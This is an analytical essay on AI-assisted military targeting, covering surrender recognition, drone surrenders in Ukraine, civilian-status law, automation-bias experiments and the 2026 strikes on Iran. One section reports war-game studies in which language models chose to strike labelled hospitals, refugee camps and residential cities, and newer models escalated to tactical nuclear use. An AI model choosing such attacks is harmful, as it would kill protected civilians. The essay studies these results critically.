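
In household tests, the correct answers are known, but armies have few confirmed cases of hostile intent. Newer models need fewer training examples because their earlier training covered a great deal about roads, farms and bombs, but testers still need confirmed cases to check them against. To show that a system catches 90 percent of bomb-layers, plus or minus five percentage points, a tester needs about 140 confirmed bomb-layers on video. To be 95 percent confident that it falsely flags fewer than one farmer in 1,000, the tester needs about 3,000 confirmed farmers and no false alarms. The army would have to repeat much of this testing in places where people behave differently. An army also tends to record the people it killed as hostile, and a model trained on those records would learn to repeat the army's mistakes.

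Fighters know they are being watched, unlike the characters in a benchmark. A bomb-layer who carries a shovel and works in the hours when farmers water their fields is trying to make his actions as likely for a farmer as for a bomb-layer. If he succeeds, even a perfect program can only return the prior, its estimate before it observed him. Fighters can disguise their phone data too. A former American drone operator told The Intercept in 2014 that Taliban leaders, knowing that the US tracked phones, would put their SIM cards in a bag at meetings and each take a different one home. A more capable model could look for signs that are harder to fake, such as where a man got his materials over several weeks. But his side can also use capable models to learn what an innocent routine looks like.

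Better models could help most with unfamiliar customs. A model trained on many texts about Afghanistan could have shown the crew watching the Uruzgan convoy that dawn prayer was not evidence of a threat, and it could list reasons for digging at night that the crew had never heard of. Li and colleagues warn that researchers have done too little testing across cultures, so an army would need to check such advice with people from the area. Even a model trained on texts describing how villages share water in turns may lack local details, such as whose turn it is tonight.

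However well a model reasons, it cannot recover a fact that no sensor recorded and nobody wrote down. A better model could still detect that the fact is missing, report that the video leaves the two explanations about as likely as before, and suggest who might know. For the man digging by the road, that could be the villager who keeps the list of water turns, and somebody would have to go and ask him.

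## Recognising surrender, injury and civilian status

Suppose the drone crew has correctly concluded that the man by the road is burying a bomb. Then he hears the drone, drops his shovel and raises his hands. The crew could lawfully have killed him a few seconds earlier, but it probably no longer can.

Article 41 of Additional Protocol I forbids attacks on anyone whom the attacker recognises, or in the circumstances should recognise, as *hors de combat* (out of the fight). That covers people who are in the enemy's power, who clearly express an intention to surrender, or who cannot defend themselves because they are unconscious, wounded or sick. They lose this protection if they commit a hostile act or try to escape. *Targeting people* (2019), a policy note by the British disarmament group Article 36, adds that attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is not protected,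 and must not fight on the basis that there will be no survivors.

| Element of Article 41 | What a camera may show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Intention to surrender | Raised hands, a dropped weapon, a written sign | Whether the gesture means surrender, and whether it is genuine |
| Wounds or unconsciousness | Blood, a body that does not move | Whether the person can still fight |
| No hostile act | A shot, a thrown grenade | A radio call directing fire, a hidden weapon |
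| No attempt to escape | A man running | Whether he is fleeing his captors or taking cover from shells |

The words "should recognise" mean that an attacker cannot avoid the rule by failing to look. If a weapon's software cannot detect surrender, the commander who launches the weapon has to consider whether it is likely to encounter anyone surrendering.

### Why surrender is hard for a machine

In *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (2015), the philosopher Robert Sparrow makes the best-known case that machines will struggle to recognise surrender. He argues that a weapon able to identify enemy soldiers would still have to detect actions such as dropping their rifles, leaving cover and putting up their hands. It would also have to interpret those actions correctly, because signals differ between countries and kinds of unit. A tank crew that surrenders usually turns the turret backwards, opens the hatches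 and stands on or beside the tank. Air-to-air combat has no widely agreed surrender signal.

Sparrow argues that surrender is an act of communication. A soldier who surrenders intends to stop fighting and put himself in the enemy's hands. He also intends the enemy to see this, and to make it so plain that missing it would be unreasonable. If he means it, giving the signal is itself the surrender, much as saying "I promise" is making a promise. An observer therefore has to recognise the soldier's intention as well as his posture.

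Soldiers can also fake surrender to gain an advantage, which the law of war forbids as perfidy. Troops could raise their hands whenever a robot approached and start fighting again when it had gone. If its makers programmed it to fire at anyone suspected of faking, it would kill some people who were sincere. Even a robot that had recorded one false surrender would have to judge whether the same unit's next surrender was real.

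The part of this argument about vision is out of date. Sparrow expected the problem to last perhaps several decades, but software that locates a person's joints can now detect raised arms in a clear, close view. Interpreting the gesture is still difficult, though probably easier than inferring hostile intent, because someone who wants to surrender has every reason to signal it plainly, while someone laying a bomb tries to look like a farmer.

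People also disagree about how reliable a machine would have to be. Sparrow considers requiring it to match what soldiers actually achieve, to match soldiers who make every reasonable effort, or to be nearly perfect. He doesn't choose between these standards, but says that people who judge the rules of war by their consequences should accept the lowest. Even that standard is hard to apply, because nobody seems to have measured how often soldiers recognise surrender.

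The time between launch and impact also matters. A heavy American torpedo may run for up to forty minutes. If the target ship surrenders before it hits, Sparrow calls the result a tragedy but not a crime, since a person checked the target before firing. He says such a weapon is on a "tight leash". A robot submarine that hunts for weeks is on a "long leash", and may attack ships that no person has looked at. Sparrow says he remains conflicted about long-leash weapons that cannot reliably recognise surrender.

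The risk also depends on the base rate, meaning the share of soldiers who are surrendering. Suppose a roaming weapon fails to recognise 10 percent of surrenders and attacks everyone it does not recognise as surrendering. If one soldier in 50 is surrendering, about one attack in 500 will hit a surrendering soldier. If a third are surrendering, about one in 21 will. The weapon would therefore attack surrendering soldiers most often when used against an army that was already collapsing.

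### Beacons, patience and the human record

One possible solution is an agreed surrender signal that machines can read. Sparrow considers a radio beacon that a unit could switch on to surrender. Ships, aircraft and armoured vehicles might carry one, but he finds it implausible that every infantry soldier would, let alone every insurgent. A soldier whose beacon was broken could not surrender unless the weapon also recognised gestures, which is the problem the beacon was meant to avoid. Sparrow thinks it more promising to confine autonomous weapons to settings where surrender is rare or easy to recognise, such as attacks on submerged submarines.

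Another reply is that a machine can risk waiting. In *Beyond the Ban*, Trabucco and Heller describe the roboticist Ronald Arkin's argument that a robot has no instinct for self-preservation, so it can keep gathering information even if the enemy may destroy it, while a frightened soldier may shoot first. This removes much of the problem of faked surrender, because an army that would lose one robot and no lives to a trick can treat every surrender as real.

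Waiting is harder when the robot is protecting soldiers nearby or a drone's battery is running out. A commander also has to be willing to lose the robot. The advantage comes from having no crew on board, so an operator steering a drone from a bunker can wait as safely as software can.

Defenders of autonomous weapons also point to human errors. Trabucco and Heller report that in the 1991 Gulf War, friendly fire caused 24 percent of American casualties and destroyed 27 of the 35 American armoured vehicles lost. They also cite experiments in which people who were holding a gun were more likely to think others were holding one. The vehicle figure is high partly because the Iraqis destroyed so few, and none of these results measures how a machine would have done. Trabucco and Heller acknowledge that nobody has systematically compared humans with machines, though they expect machines to do better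 eventually in at least some situations. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) describes modern autonomous weapons more confidently, as a step towards less brutal wars.

Some human failures stem from legal advice more than from perception. Articles of War's *The Legal and Practical Challenges of Surrendering to Drones* (2023) recounts that an American helicopter crew in the Iraq War killed two insurgents who were trying to surrender. The crew relied on legal advice that people on the ground cannot surrender to an aircraft, so a better camera would not have prevented the deaths.

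The reasoning behind such advice is that surrender normally ends in custody, and a helicopter crew cannot take prisoners. The two American majors who wrote the article prefer the more common view that whether a soldier can surrender to an aircraft depends on the circumstances. They argue that a drone operator who sees a soldier's raised hands and leads him to troops nearby has accepted his surrender, just as a lone infantryman would, even if the drone is unarmed. They say the person surrendering must make his intention clear. But once he has, they note, the American military manual does not allow troops to refuse his surrender because guarding prisoners would be inconvenient.

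### Surrenders to drones and ground robots in Ukraine

In late November 2022, Ukraine released footage of a Russian soldier who threw down his weapon, raised his hands and followed a drone to the place of his capture, as Articles of War's *The “I Want to Live” Project and Technologically-Enabled Surrender* describes. The surrender was unplanned, according to Deccan Herald's *Surrender to a drone*, but its success persuaded the Ukrainian military to create a procedure for surrendering to drones.

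*Russian soldiers may surrender to Ukrainian drones* (Ukrainska Pravda, 2022) describes the procedure. A soldier first contacts a Ukrainian project called "I Want to Live", which tells him where to go and when. He has to be punctual because the drone cannot fly for long. When he sees it, he raises his hands, and the operator acknowledges him by moving the drone up and down. The drone then leads him at walking speed towards Ukrainian positions. The National Resistance Center, a Ukrainian defence ministry site, tells soldiers to wait for another drone if the first one's battery runs out.

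This procedure avoids most of the difficulties Sparrow describes, because the soldier has already explained his intention in words. The operator knows who is coming and why, so the raised hands only confirm the soldier's intention. Many later surrenders were not arranged in advance in this way.

| Date and place | Signal | Who interpreted it |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023, Bakhmut | Weapon thrown aside, raised hands, improvised gestures | Drone pilot and his unit |
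| July 2025, Kharkiv region | A cardboard sign | Robot and drone operators |
| January 2026, near Lyman | Men took off their gear and lay down | Almost certainly a remote operator |

A drone with explosives was ready to attack the Russian soldier at Bakhmut before he surrendered, according to a commander quoted in McCluskey, Dean and Voitovych's *Ukrainians were ‘ready to eliminate’ Russian soldier before dramatic surrender, commander says*. Espreso reports that the Ukrainians dropped a note offering to take him prisoner, and he gestured that his own side would kill him if he accepted. He eventually agreed and walked under the drone for nearly an hour and a half. Ukrinform's *Russian soldier surrenders to Ukraine’s drone near Bakhmut* (2023) quotes the commander's claim that Russian troops did fire at the soldier's back.

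A program trained only to detect raised hands could not have understood the soldier's objection to the note. But human judgement also had a weakness here, because the pilot reportedly said he spared the man because he felt sorry for him. A soldier who has thrown away his weapon and raised his hands has a right to protection, which should not depend on the pilot's pity.

In the Kharkiv case, a ground robot carrying three anti-tank mines blew up at the entrance to a Russian dugout. Euromaidan Press' *First battlefield capitulation to robots* reports that a second robot was approaching when two survivors held up a sign reading "We want to surrender". The operators, who had orders to hit the dugout again, instead used a small drone to guide the men away. Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian assault brigade captures Russian troops using only drones and robots* (2025) gives a similar account, but both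 reports rely on the brigade that carried out the attack. Current software could easily have read the sign, but somebody would have had to programme the robot to stop in response.

Reports of the January 2026 surrender of three Russian soldiers to a Ukrainian ground robot disagree about whether a person was controlling it. Euromaidan Press' *For first time in history, Ukrainian combat AI-robot takes captive three Russian* (2026) calls the machine autonomous. Litnarovych, in *This Ukrainian AI Robot Just Captured Three Russian Soldiers*, describes it as remotely operated, despite the headline, and so does Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive*. The confusion may come from the robot's software, which can detect and track targets, according to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Droid TW 7.62 UGV Helps Repel Russian Assault*. That would let it mark the three men on the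 operator's screen, but none of these accounts credits it with recognising their surrender.

Soldiers who surrender to a machine do not always know that it is one. In Euromaidan Press' *Russians surrendered to Ukrainian robot without knowing it was robot* (2026), a Ukrainian instructor describes Russians who gave up after hearing a machine gun nearby. Only the Ukrainians knew that the gun was on a robot. The Russians meant their signal for a human gunner, and an army that sent an autonomous weapon into the same position would have to expect signals of the same kind.

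The totals come from governments at war. Ukraine's defence minister said that more than 100 Russians surrendered to drone units in the winter of 2026 (Khomenko, 2026, *Ukrainian Drone Units Forced Over 100 Russian Soldiers to Surrender This Winter*). In October, Ukraine said it had captured more than 250 in an operation that used ground robots. Kottasová and Vlasova (2026), in *Ukraine says it forced 250 Russian soldiers to surrender in daring operation*, could not verify that claim, but report that crews controlled the robots from command centres and soldiers guarded the prisoners. Hunger also played a part, since some captured men described eating bark and grass. Russia publishes such stories too. *Дрон помог военному ВСУ выйти к российским позициям для сдачи в плен* (RIA Novosti, 2026) reports that a Russian drone guided a Ukrainian soldier into captivity.

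People, rather than software, appear to have interpreted the surrender signal in all the well-described cases. These cases are also successes that armies chose to publish. Nobody has counted the soldiers who died after raising their hands to a drone, so the rate at which operators miss or ignore surrender is unknown.

### Attacks on people who had surrendered or were wounded

Some killings in this war were clearly deliberate. In February 2025 the UN's human rights monitors in Ukraine said they had recorded 79 executions of captured Ukrainian soldiers, in 24 incidents, since the end of August 2024. Russian troops shot many of them on the spot after they surrendered. Khomenko also mentions a report that Russian commanders fired on one of their own men as he tried to surrender. An autonomous weapon programmed to spare anyone with raised hands might have behaved better than these soldiers, but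 an army that wanted no prisoners could programme its weapons to ignore the gesture.

Wounded people are harder to recognise because many of them cannot signal. Both sides have published videos of small drones dropping grenades on soldiers who appear to be wounded. Viewers can seldom tell from these videos whether the attack was lawful, because a wound protects a soldier only if it leaves him unable to defend himself. A soldier who keeps firing despite a shattered leg, for example, is still a lawful target.

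A sleeping soldier is a lawful target and an unconscious one is protected, but the two may look the same from above. A soldier may also lie still in the hope that the drone will take him for dead. Infrared alone does not show whether he is alive, because a body stays warm for hours after death. Watching for longer can reveal breathing, crawling or a reaction to noise. The US research agency DARPA has been running a competition in which drones and ground robots look for casualties and assess their breathing, injuries and alertness from a distance. The competition is meant to help medics, but an operator could use similar measurements before an attack if the drone could stay close enough for long enough.

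### When a civilian takes part in the fighting

Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. In 2009 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and helps develop the law of war, published guidance under which an act counts as direct participation only if it meets three criteria. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (Saito, Godsoe and Tan, 2026) explains these criteria.

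| Criterion | What the act must do | What a camera may show | What needs context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of harm | Be likely to harm a side's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy protected people or objects | A weapon, a damaged bridge | What a pipe contains, whom a cable serves |
| Direct causation | Cause the harm in one step, or form an integral part of a specific joint operation that does | A man planting a bomb | Where a truckload of shells is going, what a phone call is about |
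| Belligerent nexus | Aim to support one side by harming the other | Very little | Whether the motive is war, robbery or a private feud |

The requirement of direct causation excludes much of the help that fighters need. Under the ICRC's guidance, a civilian who keeps watch during an ambush or plants a roadside bomb takes a direct part, but one who pays for weapons or assembles or smuggles the bomb's parts does not. Critics of the guidance, including the legal scholar Michael Schmitt, think bomb-makers should count. States do not have to follow the ICRC's view, so two armies could agree on everything a bomb-maker did and still disagree about whether they may attack him.

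Software that scores people by their contacts is poorly suited to the ICRC's test, which depends on what a person does in a specific act. The software measures how close someone is to known fighters, and a lookout, a financier and a fighter's brother may all be equally close. Timing also matters, so a video of a man planting a bomb on Monday does not by itself justify killing him on Thursday, unless he is a fighting member of an armed group.

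Under the guidance, the belligerent nexus depends on the purpose of the act, as far as the circumstances reveal it, rather than on the person's state of mind. The main exception is someone who is unaware of the part he is playing, such as a driver who does not know his car contains a remote-controlled bomb. On video, he would look the same as a driver who did know.

Saito and colleagues describe a case that would be hard to classify even if the observer knew every fact. A civilian gives an autonomous hacking system a goal and walks away, and the system chooses and carries out the attacks. Because the harm doesn't follow in one step and no one else takes part in the operation, the criteria would class the civilian with weapons researchers. Saito and colleagues argue that this classification conflicts with the purpose of the rule.

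### Language models with a list of targets

An observer can recognise that a target is civilian and still attack it. In May 2025 a UN commission of inquiry found that Russian drone operators who could see their targets on live video had deliberately attacked civilians in and around Kherson. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested whether language models would also choose civilian targets that were clearly labelled.

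He ran 90 simulations of an air war, 30 with each of three models. In each simulation, one model played six invented countries for 14 turns and could choose up to three actions per country per turn. The 30 possible actions included diplomacy, cyber operations and 15 kinds of strike: five on military targets, five on "dual-use" targets such as power stations and railways, and five on civilian targets (an airport, a refugee camp, a religious gathering, a hospital and a residential city).

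| Model | Simulations with any civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 67% | 3.5 | 17.4 |
| GPT-4o | about 33% | 1.5 | 16.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 17% | 0.9 | 14.8 |

All three models sometimes chose targets that an army may not attack. Llama was the worst. It struck civilian targets in a larger share of simulations than either of the other two models, and both differences were statistically clear. Only the difference between Llama and Gemini was statistically clear for the number of civilian strikes per simulation. Where Drinkall set the war made little difference to civilian strikes. The models' choices became more harmful as the war went on. Drinkall assigned each dual-use and civilian target a rough death toll based on past attacks, and the average per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last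 five.

The percentages in the first column are higher than the rates for individual decisions. Six countries with three actions each over 14 turns can take up to 252 actions, so Llama's 3.5 civilian strikes were about 1.4 percent of the possible total, and Gemini's 0.9 were about 0.4 percent. A longer simulation would give each model more chances to choose at least one civilian strike. The dual-use strikes are harder to judge, because an attack on a railway can be lawful if its military value is high enough, and the model had no details for assessing that value.

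Drinkall warns that offering so many strikes may have encouraged aggression, and he did not test people on the same task. The results therefore don't show whether a model would choose better or worse than an officer. They also don't measure recognition, because the menu already labelled the hospital.

The three models are also old now. In February 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London reported that newer ones, including GPT-5.2, used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of his 21 simulated crises. That suggests newer models can still make extreme choices in war games, but Payne tested nuclear escalation between two powers, so his results cannot be used to update Drinkall's rates for hospitals and refugee camps. An army considering a current model would have to repeat the test with that model and give its own officers the same options.

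## When people and machines judge together

Maven and Lavender both pass their results to people, who are supposed to catch the software's mistakes. Success depends on whether the advice is right and whether the person follows it, which gives four possible outcomes.

| | Person follows the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Correct use | Algorithm aversion |
| Advice is wrong | Automation bias | Correct rejection |

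Automation bias can also lead people to do nothing. Someone who relies on an alarm may overlook an obvious danger because the alarm did not sound. Psychologists call this an error of omission.

To tell the four outcomes apart, a researcher has to record the person's own answer before showing the advice. Otherwise, an officer who agrees with the software because he checked the video looks the same as one who agrees because he trusts the software.

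### Petrov, the Vincennes and the Patriot batteries

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker near Moscow when the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites reported an American nuclear missile launch, and then four more. The computer rated the warning as highly reliable. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm, and he was right. The satellites had picked up sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

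Petrov had information that the satellites did not provide. He expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles, he knew the system was new and imperfect, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. He was still far from certain, and later put the odds of a real attack at about fifty-fifty.

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The crew had mistaken the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter. Kahn and colleagues cite the case as an example of algorithm aversion. They write that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected the identification.

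The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, gives a different account. Aegis tracked the aircraft accurately but could not determine its type. Identifying it was the crew's job, and they had labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy" because it took off from an airfield that Iran's air force shared with airlines. The investigators compared the system's recordings with what crew members had told their captain.

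| | What Aegis recorded | What crew members reported |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing, at about 12,000 feet | Descending towards the ship |
| Speed | About 380 knots | About 450 knots |
| Identification signal | A type that civilian and military aircraft both use | Also a military code associated with Iranian F-14s |

The investigators thought the military code had probably come from another aircraft on the ground at the airfield, and that an operator had wrongly attached it to the airliner. They found no technical fault that explained the reports of a descent, and suggested that stress and the expectation of an attack had led people to misread the data. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. Captain Will Rogers had less than four minutes between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire, and the large screens in front of him did not show altitude.

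In the Vincennes incident, the system held accurate data, but people misread it or passed it on wrongly. The incident is a poor example of algorithm aversion because nobody rejected a correct identification by a machine. Showing the altitude on the captain's screen might have helped, but teaching the crew to trust computers more would not have fixed these errors.

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to Kuwait, killing its crew, Kevin Main and David Williams. The Patriot software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and the jet's identification signal had apparently failed. A British inquiry found that the software's criteria for such missiles were too broad. The Patriot crew accepted the classification. They believed a missile was heading for them and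 had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

Ten days later another Patriot battery killed Lieutenant Nathan White, an American Navy pilot, after its software produced a false track of a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the commander ordered the launchers to be ready, and the battery fired because it was in automatic mode. If so, nobody decided to shoot at that track, and the commander did not realise that the order to get ready was the last human decision.

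The Patriot crews also faced a very low base rate of missile attacks. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, counted nine ballistic missile attacks in that war and about 41,000 coalition aircraft flights. With more than 4,000 friendly flights for every attack, even a system that rarely mistook an aircraft for a missile could do so several times.

### Aircraft identification by cadets and the public

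These cases are famous because of how they ended, so they can't show how often people follow bad advice or reject good advice. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tried to measure this in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's, then received advice and could change their answer.

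People with the least experience and knowledge of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little more were the most likely to rely on it too much, and over-reliance levelled off among people with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare the pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. Few participants knew much about AI, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both of the study's questions about it correctly.

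In May 2025 Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Each person learned to tell friendly from enemy aircraft by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five untimed practice rounds, they classified ten aircraft, some partly hidden, with either 10 or 7 seconds for each.

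After their first answer, participants usually received advice from a supposed AI system or human analyst. They were told that the adviser either had been extensively tested or was still being tested. Under either description, the advice was equally likely to be right or wrong. In one in nine cases, participants received no advice and could not change their answer.

The main comparison covers AI advice on the five easier aircraft, where the participant could see enough to work out the answer.

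| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Trials analysed | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed answer to follow wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Counted as rejecting right advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Estimated chance of following wrong advice when given it | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The percentages in the second and third rows are easy to misread because their totals seem to include every trial with AI advice on the easier aircraft, whether the advice was right or wrong. Four of the nine conditions involved AI advice, and each participant judged five easier aircraft, so the 236 cadets should have produced about 524 such trials and the 702 members of the public about 1,560. The published totals are close to these numbers.

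The 3.9 and 9.0 percent figures therefore include many trials in which the advice was right, so nobody could follow wrong advice. The last row comes from a separate analysis of only the trials with wrong advice, which also adjusts for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. The cadets still did much better, but for both groups the risk of following wrong advice was about twice as high as in the first figures.

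The 45 percent figure is more misleading. Only about half of the trials had correct advice, so if all 229 cases were real rejections, the cadets rejected correct advice almost nine times out of ten. More likely, the count includes cadets whose first answer was already right and who had nothing to change. The cadets were right 77 percent of the time in practice, and at that rate they would have started with the right answer in about 200 of their roughly 258 trials with correct advice.

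Kahn and colleagues conclude that both groups were much more prone to algorithm aversion than to automation bias, but the counts don't support this if most of the supposed rejections were agreements. The counts also cannot show that the two groups were equally averse, because the cadets probably had fewer wrong first answers to correct. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

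The finding on automation bias is stronger, but the cadets' advantage may not have come from military training. In the practice rounds, the public were right only 52 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50 percent. People who are nearly guessing have good reason to take advice from a system that may be more accurate. The analysis adjusted for practice scores, but five rounds without time pressure are a rough measure of skill.

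The groups differed in other ways too. The public answered in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and the cadets answered three years later. All the cadets attended an American military academy, while the public came from nine countries. The cadets were 72 percent male, compared with 43 percent of the public. They also knew more about AI, but in the combined sample, people with more AI background were no less likely to follow wrong advice. That weakens the argument that education about AI explains the difference, although a simple statistical test could miss the curved relationship that Horowitz and Kahn found earlier.

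The cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of cases when the adviser was described as well tested and in 4.6 percent when it was described as still undergoing testing. The public hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response as a sign of sound judgement. It would be sensible in an army whose tests were reliable, but in this experiment the description had no bearing on whether the advice was right.

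The advice was also wrong half the time, which is much worse than any army would knowingly accept. People tend to check less when a system is nearly always right, according to a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, so the cadets might have made more errors with a more accurate system. The experiment didn't measure errors of omission.

### Deciding whether to fire on a drone target

Colin Holbrook and colleagues found much greater reliance on AI in two experiments published in 2024. Participants, most of whom took part online, imagined operating an armed drone. They saw a rapid series of aerial images, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember which symbol it had carried and decide whether to fire a missile. A robot or AI adviser then agreed or disagreed at random.

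When the robot adviser disagreed with them, people changed their identification 58 percent of the time in the first experiment and 67 percent in the second. Before the task, the researchers had shown them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the destruction a drone strike can cause, so they had reason to take the decision seriously. Making the robot look or behave more like a person had little effect.

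Their first answers were right about 70 percent of the time. When a random adviser disagrees, someone who starts at 70 percent and changes six out of ten answers will be right only 46 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent if they ignored the adviser.

Holbrook's percentages cover only cases of disagreement, so they are not comparable with the 3.9 and 9.0 percent from the aircraft experiment. If practice scores are a fair guide to first answers, wrong advice contradicted a right answer in about 200 of the cadets' trials and 410 of the public's. On that estimate, the cadets changed their answer in about 10 percent of those trials and the public in about 35 percent, both still well below Holbrook's figures.

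One likely reason is that Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory to judge the advice by, while the others had up to ten seconds to check specific features of an aircraft. In both experiments, people gave their own answer before they saw the advice. Armies could require this too, but Holbrook's results suggest that it helps little when a person's own evidence is weak. His participants were mostly untrained civilians, so the size of the effect in a drone crew is unknown.

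### When a second judgement helps

A person and a program can be more accurate together than alone if they make different mistakes, as face examiners and algorithms tend to do. Suppose a program correctly judges whether a building is military 95 percent of the time, an analyst with separate evidence is right 80 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. For every 100 buildings, on average, both will be right on 76, both will be wrong on 1, and they will disagree on 23.

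When the analyst and the program agree, they are wrong about once in 77 times. When they disagree, the program is right 19 times out of 23. If the analyst always overruled it, the pair would be no more accurate than he is alone. But a disagreement is a good reason to wait and find out more. If nobody can wait, requiring both to agree that a building is military before a strike would prevent most attacks on civilian buildings, though it would also spare some military ones.

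This benefit depends on the analyst having information that the program did not use. If both rely on a record that wrongly lists a building as a barracks, their agreement only shows that the program read the record correctly. The analyst needs another source, such as a recent photograph or a call to someone who knows the street, as well as the time to get it and the authority to stop the strike.

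Suppose software recommends 1,000 targets and 100 of them are wrong. Suppose also that reviewers who examine targets properly reject 80 percent of the wrong ones and 5 percent of the right ones.

| Conditions for the reviewer | Wrong targets approved | Share of approved targets that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Separate evidence and enough time | 20 | 2.3% |
| Uses the same faulty records that caused 60 of the errors | 68 | 7.4% |
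| Has time to check only a quarter and approves the rest | 80 | 8.3% |
| Approves everything | 100 | 10% |

A person approved every target in all four cases, so an army could truthfully report that a human made the final decision in each, even though the number of wrong strikes differs by a factor of five.

### How speed and volume weaken review

At ten minutes per target, one person needs about 167 hours to check 1,000 targets. An army that wants to attack them within a day can employ more reviewers, check each target less carefully or check fewer targets. One Israeli officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each person the Lavender system had marked. Kahn and colleagues think it likely that early reports of such short reviews were wrong and that the system's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept.

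Commanders can cause the same harm as biased reviewers even when no reviewer is biased. If standing orders tell staff to approve every target above a certain score, training a reviewer to be sceptical will not help unless the orders change. Kahn and colleagues make a similar point about procedures that require people to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy justifies.

Combining data on one screen saves time, but it can make evidence look more independent than it is. An analyst may see a map label, a target record and a software recommendation that all agree, without realising that the label and the recommendation both came from the record. To find out, the analyst would have to look up the source of each, and there is no time for that in a short review.

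As targeting software improves, the reviewer finds its mistakes harder to catch, because people overlook a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. The reviewer also seldom learns whether the people he approved for attack were fighters, so he cannot tell whether he is checking too little.

Airport security agencies deal with a similar problem by inserting fake weapons into X-ray images of bags, to keep screeners alert and measure how many they find. An army could also insert wrong targets into its reviewers' work, provided it removed them before anyone could attack them. It would then know what share of errors its reviewers caught, which it cannot learn by counting approvals or checking that a person was present.

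Witnesses told the US Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). By then, the war with Iran had given them a current example.

### AI-assisted targeting in Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. According to Kahn and colleagues, US Central Command reportedly used the Maven Smart System to get information to senior commanders within minutes, which had previously taken hours or days. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, cites Reuters for the claim that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes. In March the Pentagon made Maven a "program of record", which gives it long-term status and is meant to secure its funding.

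"Supported" could mean that Maven found a target, ranked it, or only displayed information that people had collected years earlier. The number of strikes also isn't enough to work out how long people spent checking each target. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets on the first day. A single reviewer working round the clock would have had 86 seconds for each, but 20 reviewers on duty at all times would have had about 29 minutes. Planners may have chosen and checked many fixed targets, such as naval bases, long before the war.

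The Pentagon had reduced the staff who might have provided an independent check. Its Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response programme, launched in 2022, called for real-time maps of where civilians were and deeper analysis of risks before an attack. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) describes how the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025. Current and former officials told Allam that the policies would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm over the previous year, though nobody can test that.

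Central Command's civilian-harm team shrank from ten people to one, according to *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026). Even ten people could not have examined 13,500 strikes in detail, but they could have focused on targets near schools and hospitals.

### The Minab school

On the first day of the war, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. UN and Iranian officials reported that at least 168 people died, more than 100 of them under 12 (Livingstone, 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*). A later UN figure is 157, and there is no final count.

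The school was less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces. It had once been inside the base's perimeter. Satellite images analysed by Amnesty International show that a wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016.

An Associated Press investigation found that at least one American missile struck the school. A UN fact-finding mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, according to *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, an AP story from September carried by Gulf News. The mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, and ruled out a stray missile or accidental damage from an attack on the base.

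If that is right, the missile worked and the mistake came earlier, when a person or a system selected the building. That would not show that anyone knew the building was a school. The legal scholar Gabor Rona argues that the mission could have done more to make its case convincing (Rona, 2026, *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*). The White House and State Department rejected the report, but in the statements AP quotes, they criticize the UN Human Rights Council and do not address where the missile was aimed.

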